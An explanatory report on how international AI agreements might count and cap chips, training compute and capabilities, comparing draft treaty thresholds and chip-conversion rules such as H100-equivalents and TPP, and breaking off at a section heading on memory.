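# Counting AI compute and capabilities for international agreements

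## What a treaty count is and what there is to count in AI

Arms control treaties often set totals. The parties name a kind of weapon, agree how to count it and fix how many each may keep. Some researchers and politicians want governments to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, and an agreement to do so might also need totals. It could count the specialised chips that AI runs on, the computation that goes into a model, or perhaps what the finished model can do. As far as is publicly known, no AI treaty with such a total exists. There are, however, proposals, export rules that already assign a number to each chip, and about a century of treaties in which governments counted warships, warheads and tanks.

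Many arms agreements don't require counting. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes treaties that keep a technology from spreading, bans on a weapon, restrictions on how armies use it, and arms limitation treaties, which let the parties build the weapon but cap the quantity. A ban needs a good definition but very little counting, since the permitted number is zero. Limits on AI computing would mostly be arms limitation, because the chips also have many ordinary uses and few people want to get rid of them.

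### The parts of a count

A treaty count has an item, a unit, a counting rule, a ceiling and a way to check. The item is the thing the parties agree to count, such as a missile launcher. A careless definition of the item can make the rest ineffective. For example, before the First World War, states banned poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters.

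The unit is what the total is measured in, such as launchers, warheads or tons. The counting rule sets how many units each item adds to the total, and the ceiling is the highest total a party may hold. The check can be an on-site inspection, an exchange of declarations or, as with the SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, monitoring by each side's own intelligence service.

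An attribution rule counts each item as a fixed number of warheads, whatever its actual load. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each deployed Trident II submarine missile counted as eight warheads. A submarine with 24 launchers, one missile in each, therefore added 24 × 8 = 192 warheads to the American total. It would still have added 192 if the navy had put only four warheads on each missile, for an actual load of 96. The rule was practical because satellite photographs can show a submarine but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

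The figure of 192 also leaves out the accuracy of the missiles, the power of the warheads and how much of the year the submarine spends at sea. Both governments agreed to use it as a convention. Negotiators would know that their countries could have equal totals under such a rule and still differ a good deal in strength.

Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, simple prohibitions have held better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The American and Soviet treaties had complicated rules about which weapons each side could build, but they note that those treaties had other advantages, since they needed only two parties and limited peacetime production rather than conduct in war. A count of AI computing would almost certainly need complicated rules, so this evidence suggests it is more likely to work between two or three governments than among fifty.

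They add that a rule is harder to keep if a state can break it by accident. This is a serious worry for AI because private companies own most of the advanced chips, whereas armies own their missiles. A government that has never required those companies to report their holdings may not know how many chips its country has.

### What there is to count in AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, over weeks or months of computation on text, images and other data, until the model performs its tasks well. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both usually happen on AI chips, which are processors built mainly for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one task together.

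Chips are the most tangible thing to count. They have serial numbers, and a visitor to a data centre can look at them. Another option is to count the electrical power of data centres in megawatts, which outsiders can estimate from grid connections and cooling equipment. But newer chips generally do more computing per watt, so a fixed number of megawatts supports more AI over time.

Two further candidates have confusingly similar names. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and gives the speed of a chip or a cluster, while a total of FLOP gives the amount of work done in training a model. The relation is the one between the speed of a car and the distance it has driven:

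training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s. Ten thousand of them have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose the cluster achieves 40% of its peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand H100s at the same efficiency would reach the same total in 200 days.

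A ceiling on FLOP/s would therefore treat these two clusters differently, while a ceiling on FLOP per training run would treat them alike. The choice affects how the other party can check compliance. Its inspectors can examine installed equipment directly, but they have to reconstruct a finished training run from records. However, installed speed does not show what the owner uses the machines for, since a hall of chips serving customers can have the same FLOP/s as one training a new model.

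Even a single chip's speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean coarser numbers and usually faster arithmetic. The 989 trillion operations per second above is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, and it is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Unless the treaty fixed the precision, two honest officials could declare speeds for the same building that differ by a factor of about two. The treaty would also have to specify how to add different kinds of chips together, perhaps by expressing each as a fraction or multiple of one H100.

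Finally, governments could try to count what the models can do. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. Capabilities are the closest to what worries people about AI, but measuring them is the least like ordinary counting. Two clusters of 10,000 identical chips make 20,000 chips, but two models that each solve half of a test may solve the same half. A capability limit would therefore apply more naturally to a country's best model than to a total across all its models.

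### Why governments would want a total

A government that signs a limit wants to know what it and the other side are giving up. With AI, this is hard to see from the raw facts. American companies can buy Nvidia's newest products. China can buy, under licence, nothing better than the H200, a second-tier chip, and has ordered few of those while it builds up its own chip industry, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese firms have also rented computing power in data centres abroad, which Washington moved to restrict on 16 November 2026. A treaty therefore needs a rule for whether a chip in a third country counts for the state where it stands, the state of its owner or the state of the firm that rents it.

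The choice of unit can change which country is ahead. Suppose Country A has one million chips and Country B has two million, each 40% as fast as one of A's. B leads by two to one if the treaty counts chips, but A leads by 1.0 to 0.8 if it counts installed speed. If A has scattered its chips over fifty sites and B has put most of its own into three large clusters, B may be better placed to train one very large model, although its total speed is lower. Company announcements would do little to settle the comparison, since one firm may publish a number of chips, another a number of megawatts and a third nothing.

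Nuclear diplomacy illustrates how an agreed total can make an argument easier to understand. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that their countries would talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) objected that China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two, which would make three-way negotiations unfair for now. Everyone can understand this objection, whether or not they accept it, because estimates of the three arsenals exist in a common unit.

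The claims about AI have no such basis. In the same article, President Trump says that the United States leads and China is second. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in chips. VOA reported Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These statements could all be true if they refer to different quantities.

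There is a case against exchanging totals at all. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off in monitoring, which is that a state has to show enough to prove that it complies, but what it shows may expose weaknesses that a rival could use. A list of a country's largest clusters, for example, would help a treaty partner check a declaration but also help someone planning sabotage. This seems a reason to choose units that reveal little beyond the total, and it would rule out counting only if no such unit could be found.

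### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, the United States and China are not publicly known to have agreed on any count. Their talks concern warnings, risks and human control.

In September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Within days Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides use different names for the subject of this dialogue. The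 American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's announcement refers to artificial intelligence.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that none of this amounts to arms control. She notes that the dialogue and the channel include no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

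The channel raises a small counting problem of its own, because the two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Such a threshold would not limit either country's chips.

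The outcome of the November exchange is less clear. Beforehand, Bessent said that the two countries should use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government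 had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The formal dialogue was apparently a separate event. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th of the month. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for November. Reports up to that date do not show whether the delegations met on the 27th or, if so, what they agreed.

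Other governments have asked for more. During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the countries represented; the United States and China did not sign. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the leaders want mandatory testing with outside review, common standards, and governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also want the UN to consider a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds".

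This call comes closer to a count than any other diplomatic text of that autumn. It has an item to count, the frontier model, and the idea of a line that a model might cross. The Tribune's account gives no test, unit or value for that line, and it mentions no ceiling on chips or training compute.

A numerical limit is politically a long way off. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and McGuire suspects that the September results were already close to the most that US-China relations will allow. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a duty is a rule of conduct and needs no national total. It does need a criterion for which systems it covers, such as a threshold in training compute or test results, or it would apply to every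 student project.

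## Choosing the quantity to limit

Governments worry about what AI systems could do, but a treaty would probably have to limit a proxy for this, such as chips, electricity or computation. The proxy should rise and fall with the danger, and another party should be able to check it. It should be hard to obey the wording of the limit while defeating its purpose, and the limit should still mean roughly the same thing a few years after the treaty is signed.

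A fixed limit on AI training compute becomes looser over time because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Negotiators of nuclear treaties had an easier time. The paper cites as a precedent the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a kiloton was as destructive in 1990 as it had been in 1974.

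### Chips and their speed

The number of chips is the easiest total to check, but it is a poor measure of the danger because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. A party could replace every chip it owned with a faster model and still report the same number.

A limit on FLOP/s closes this gap, once the parties have agreed how to convert unlike chips. But if the limit applies to each cluster, the owner can spread the chips over several sites. This used to be a bad way to train a model because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and gave comparable results. With methods like this, ten clusters just under the limit might train one model together. A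 treaty could count all chips that work on one task as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

Whether outsiders can check a limit on computing speed depends on how high the parties set it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre can be before the usual detection methods fail. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. They cite a program for classifying satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis, as they acknowledge, and intelligence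 agencies may well do better.

### Training runs, yearly use and capability

Most proposals for AI treaties since 2023 would limit the FLOP in a training run, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). They limit FLOP because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. This pattern is empirical and could weaken, so some researchers want to add other measures, such as the quality of the training data, though there is no standard way to measure that. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) is easier to define, but it generally rises with training compute anyway and is harder to monitor.

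FLOP per run does less well on the other tests. It has to be checked from records, and Al Ramiah and her co-authors warn that a developer could split one large run into many smaller ones, each below the limit, so the treaty would need a rule for what counts as part of a run. The full threefold yearly gain in efficiency also weakens a fixed limit on FLOP per run.

A limit on all the FLOP that a party uses in a year would make slicing pointless, because the slices add up to the same total. But it would also count inference. One million H100s working at 40% of their peak perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, whether their owners use them to answer customers' questions or to train a dozen models of 10²⁷ FLOP each. Most people would consider the training much more dangerous.

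Checking a yearly total would require something like an electricity meter on every chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which a small secure processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, tracks the chip's operations and issues receipts that auditors can add up. This would take several years of research. Alternatively, a licence could allow a chip a fixed number of FLOP, after which the chip would stop until an authority renewed the licence. Manufacturers might be able to do this within a year by changing the chips' built-in software, though a well-funded owner could probably tamper with it.

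Capability would be the best quantity to limit by the first criterion, and better algorithms wouldn't loosen the limit. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but the main difficulty is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. By the time test results are available, someone may already have copied the model or put it to use. Tests may also miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

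Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore give capability tests a secondary role. The treaty would limit compute, and the parties would lower the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This seems sensible because it uses tests to measure average progress, which is easier than certifying that a particular model is safe.

### The thresholds in the drafts

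Several groups of researchers have proposed thresholds. The table below draws mainly on an appendix by Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. Two of the four are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; the table gives their figures as the appendix reports them. The H100 counts are conversions at 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

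| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure of their own; they mention 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure of their own; they mention 10²⁰ FLOP/s | no figure |
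| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The second row differs from the appendix, which lists a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the original paper, 10²⁵ is an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny, not a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the appendix may reflect what the group intended.

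*A Narrow Path* would allow clusters of up to about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster that size would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which the proposal bans training runs. In practice, the speed limit would stop a developer long before the training limit did, unless the developer could combine several clusters. The largest cluster Aguirre would allow is ten times as fast and would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months, so both of his limits could matter.

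The training bans differ by a factor of a thousand mostly because one sets its limit below the compute used for existing models and the others set theirs above it. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, and estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published its design, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive than it is now. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have been above the largest publicly known training runs of 2025, so developers could have continued training at the scale of those runs under licence.

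Some of the disagreement may also be about how long the limit is meant to last. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Someone who wants a permanent limit at that level of capability could reasonably choose the lower number now, while someone who expects frequent revisions could start with the higher one.

Earlier proposals varied just as widely. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start oversight at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed starting oversight at 10²¹ FLOP and reserving runs above 10²⁴ for a single multinational institution. Miotti's later thresholds are 10,000 and 1,000 times higher, respectively. These numbers are judgements about acceptable risk rather than measurements of where the danger lies.

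### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed of the four. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, which the authors think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it.

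The count starts with the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster faster than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. It would then give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type and number, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Broken chips would still count until the technical body certified their destruction, which would prevent a country from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere.

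Developers could train models below 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would submit their code, their data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. This tier would also take capability into account, because the technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

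The chip rule and the training rule depend on each other. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers, at half their peak speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could thus reach the monitoring threshold, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the chip threshold by accident.

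The weak point is finding the clusters. The paper itself predicts that the search will become quite difficult below 100 chips. Suppose a government hid 1,000 H100s, a tenth of what Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably pick out. At 40% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, this cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. If the ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching it would take almost 80 years. A low threshold leaves a wider safety margin, but it also makes much smaller hidden sites matter. This trade-off seems to be the central difficulty in choosing the number.

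The authors acknowledge that the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI systems and the American lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They say that the political will does not exist yet and that their numbers are guesses for negotiators to revise.

### A cap on new gigawatts

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post by the investor Albert Wenger on the blog Continuations, proposes a much simpler limit, in which the United States and China agree how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Wenger thinks the next step in the race, AI systems that improve themselves, depends on huge additions of capacity, and that even a coarse limit would therefore delay it significantly. He gives no figure for the limit.

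Its great advantage is that others can check it. Data centres of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, which makes them easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. Wenger proposes that governments declare these sites, as they declare nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He would add inspections and an accounting system for chips and memory. He also argues that companies would benefit, because their customers have not yet absorbed what current models can do and no company can slow down alone.

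The gigawatt does badly on the other tests. Ten thousand H100s need roughly 10 megawatts, so one gigawatt supports about a million of them. Running at 40% of peak speed, such a site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days and would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of Scher's ban in 42 minutes. The cap would slow the growth of capacity but leave owners free to use what they have for the largest runs in history. They could also gain speed without adding power by putting more efficient chips into existing buildings. If only sites above one gigawatt had to be declared, builders would have an obvious reason to keep sites just under that size.

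For these reasons a gigawatt cap would be a weak way to prevent a particular kind of model. It might still be a good first agreement between governments that don't trust each other, because each could watch the other's construction sites without waiting for inspectors or new hardware.

### FLOP caps and hardware caps

If better algorithms loosen every limit on computing, it matters whether the limits would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote Scher's draft, tried to find out how much computing these experiments need. He listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. All were methods for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very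 large set of data. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the FLOP/s of the hardware.

A FLOP cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may perform in a period, say 10²¹ FLOP per month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips they may own and use. At 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s would reach that monthly FLOP cap in under four days, and a cluster of 10,000 would reach it in about four minutes. The FLOP cap permits either, as long as the owner stops for the rest of the month. A hardware cap of eight H100s rules out the larger cluster but lets the smaller one run all month.

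The two caps therefore restrict different research. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reported experiments totalling about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They ran on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, so both caps would have allowed them. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, needed negligible FLOP but hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have stopped it. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only a brief trial.

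Barnett found that a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Scher's draft would let anyone keep a cluster twice that size unmonitored. This helps explain why the draft also prohibits research into more capable general AI, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

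The one-half share is a rough estimate. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method works at large scale. His count therefore understates the compute that innovation required. But researchers under a cap would plan smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the caps might block less than he calculated. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and everything that happens after pre-training.

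Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP they used grew by a factor of about 2.5 per year, and hardware speed roughly doubled each year across the whole list. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and caps well above eight chips would start to have an effect. Even so, the results suggest that negotiators should not count on a compute limit to hold back the progress that makes it obsolete.

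### Thresholds and national totals

Nearly all the numbers in the table are thresholds for one training run or one cluster, so they do not limit a country's total compute. A country running a million H100s at 40% of their peak could complete about 12,000 training runs a year, each just below 10²⁴ FLOP, without violating Scher's ban. It could also double its number of chips without breaking any threshold, as long as it declared them.

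A limit on the largest training run is enough if the fear is that one very capable model will escape human control. The national total then matters mainly because it shows how quickly the country could break out of the agreement. A training limit does not stop a rival from gaining a military or economic advantage by running millions of copies of existing models. Preventing that would require a ceiling on the country's chips or installed computing speed.

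Some of these proposals include ceilings on totals, but only for additions and without numbers. Wenger would cap new gigawatts but let other nations build more to serve their own populations. Scher and colleagues would allow the executive council to limit total annual production of AI chips, so that no party could stockpile them and then withdraw. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas that countries or blocs would coordinate internationally and divide among their own manufacturers, somewhat as OPEC coordinates oil output.

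A cap on additions eventually limits the stock. If a country may add one million chips a year and each lasts four years, its stock will settle at about four million. But the cap leaves existing differences in place for the first few years, which would favor whichever country was ahead at signing.

Production quotas also measure national strength imperfectly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, so a quota by place of manufacture would fall mostly on Taiwan. American companies design and buy most of these chips, but few of the chips would count toward the American total.

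## Converting different chips into one unit

A ceiling on chips or on installed speed needs a conversion rule, because large countries own many kinds of chip. A Chinese company may run Huawei's Ascend 910C next to Nvidia's H20, a slower version of the H200 designed for the Chinese market. Scher and colleagues convert all such chips into H100 equivalents using Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules that accounts for both a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with.

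### The TPP formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

AI models do most of their arithmetic by multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. A chip does this in one step, called a multiply-accumulate operation, and MacTOPS is how many trillions of these operations it can perform per second. Each one includes a multiplication and an addition, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied.

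The H100's speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits already includes both the multiplications and the additions. It therefore corresponds to 494.5 trillion steps per second:

TPP of an H100 = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

One H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,824, and any other chip counts as its own TPP divided by this number. The US government already adds up chips in a similar way. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that applies for a licence to export AI chips has to state the sum of the chips' TPPs.

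The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice the figure above. The higher number applies only when the model contains zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. Scher and colleagues exclude it by specifying "non-sparse" operations. An official who missed that word and also doubled the number, forgetting that FLOP/s already counts each step twice, would declare a TPP of about 63,300 for an H100, four times the correct value.

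"One H100" is also ambiguous, since Nvidia has sold several versions. The unit refers to the SXM version, the fastest. By the same calculation, the NVL version counts as 0.84 of a unit, and the version for standard PCIe slots, listed in a separate Nvidia data sheet, counts as 0.76. A treaty would have to name the version and fix the number exactly. An earlier text of the Scher agreement rounded the unit up to 15,840, which would have given a country with a million H100s about 1,000 fewer units.

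### Five chips by four measures

In the table, the number in brackets is how many H100s the chip equals on that measure alone. The H100's figures are from Nvidia's data sheet, and the other chips' figures are commonly published specifications. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth |
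|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 (1.00) | 80 GB (1.00) | 3.35 TB/s (1.00) | 900 GB/s (1.00) |
| H200 | 15,824 (1.00) | 141 GB (1.76) | 4.8 TB/s (1.43) | 900 GB/s (1.00) |
| H20 | 2,368 (0.15) | 96 GB (1.20) | 4.0 TB/s (1.19) | 900 GB/s (1.00) |
| B300 | about 36,000 (2.28) | 288 GB (3.60) | 8 TB/s (2.39) | 1,800 GB/s (2.00) |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 (0.76) | 128 GB (1.60) | 3.2 TB/s (0.96) | 784 GB/s (0.87) |

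Memory is the amount of data the chip can hold for quick access, and memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can read from or write to that memory per second. Chip-to-chip bandwidth is the speed at which chips in the same system exchange data. Makers state this last figure in different ways. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a system of 384 Ascend chips, gives network speeds for one direction only. Nvidia's figure of 900 GB/s is the total for both directions, so the table doubles the one-way figure for the Ascend.

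Outside comparisons agree reasonably well with these numbers. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200 about 32% ahead of the 910C in processing power and 50% ahead in memory bandwidth. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) puts the H200's processing power at more than six times that of the H20.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 despite having 76% more memory. A country could replace a million H100s with H200s and report the same total, although the new chips would answer users' questions faster. The H20 has only about a seventh of the H100's TPP, but its memory is both larger and faster.

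The H20's fast memory matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The chip performs about two operations with each parameter. Suppose a model has 20 billion parameters of two bytes each. An H100 needs about 12 milliseconds to read these 40 gigabytes but only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. An H20 reads the same model in 10 milliseconds and would answer a single user about 19% faster than the H100.

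Companies usually serve many users at once, since a chip can read the model's parameters once for all of them. With 100 requests together, the H100 still takes about 12 milliseconds per token. The H20's arithmetic now takes 27 milliseconds, so it is worth about 0.44 of an H100. In training, where arithmetic usually takes most of the time, it is worth about 0.15. These figures assume that chips run at peak speed, and they leave out the memory that users' conversations take up. Even so, the H20's value in H100s depends on how it is used, and a treaty would have to choose one value.

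Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but think that operations per second matter more overall. This is reasonable for an agreement about training. It is less convincing if the parties also want to limit how many copies of a finished model each can run, since memory bandwidth is often more important than TPP for inference, as McGuire notes.

### The number format changes the rate

The H100's TPP is nearly the same whether the parties calculate it with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so it stays the same if halving the bit length exactly doubles the chip's speed.

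The B300 does not follow this pattern, because Nvidia gave it extra capacity for 4-bit numbers:

| Format | B300 speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | about 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.28 |
| 8 bits | about 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.28 |
| 4 bits | about 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.79 |

The higher rate is already in use. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 60,000 to 160,000 Blackwell chips a year. It also gives this output as 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips, a rate of 3.79 Hoppers per Blackwell. IAPS does not state the number format, but the rate matches the B300's 4-bit figure. At the 16-bit rate, 227,400 Hoppers would equal about 100,000 Blackwells instead of 60,000, so China's output would appear two thirds higher even though it had made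 the same number of chips.

Four-bit numbers are useful mainly for inference, so the higher rate suits comparing how many users each country could serve, and the lower rate suits comparing training at 16 or 8 bits. The rate could change again if developers learned to train their largest models with 4-bit numbers.

The definition by Scher and colleagues doesn't settle which number format to use. It describes one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824. These are equivalent for an H100 but may differ for a B300. Under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an unmonitored cluster could have seven B300s if they are counted by 16-bit speed, but only four if they are counted by TPP at 4 bits. In the draft, a cluster's total is the sum of its chips' TPPs, which suggests that TPP should prevail, but Scher and colleagues don't specify the format for calculating it. A government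 with many Blackwell chips, such as B300s, would prefer 16 bits because its total would be lower, while its rival would prefer 4 bits.

One additional clause could specify which number format to use when calculating a chip's total processing performance (TPP). US export rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP, and a treaty could do the same. The parties could instead fix the format at 16 bits, which would be easier to explain, but manufacturers could then add 4-bit capacity that the treaty would not count.

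It also matters whether the unit counts operations on whole numbers or only those on decimals. Huawei's chip works with 16-bit decimals and 8-bit whole numbers but has no built-in support for 8-bit decimals. Read literally, a treaty that counted FLOP/s at 8 bits would give it a speed of zero. McGuire considers the missing format a real disadvantage. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei's engineers, argues that 8-bit whole numbers can be about as efficient. TPP avoids part of this dispute because it counts multiply-accumulate steps on either kind of number.

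Analysts sometimes use two conversion methods in one paper. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders convert AMD's MI325X chips into H200s by their speed at 8 bits but convert Huawei's chips by total processing performance (TPP). This has little effect on their results because the two methods give nearly the same rate for the AMD chip. For a chip like the B300, the rates could differ by two thirds.

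### Adding memory to the count

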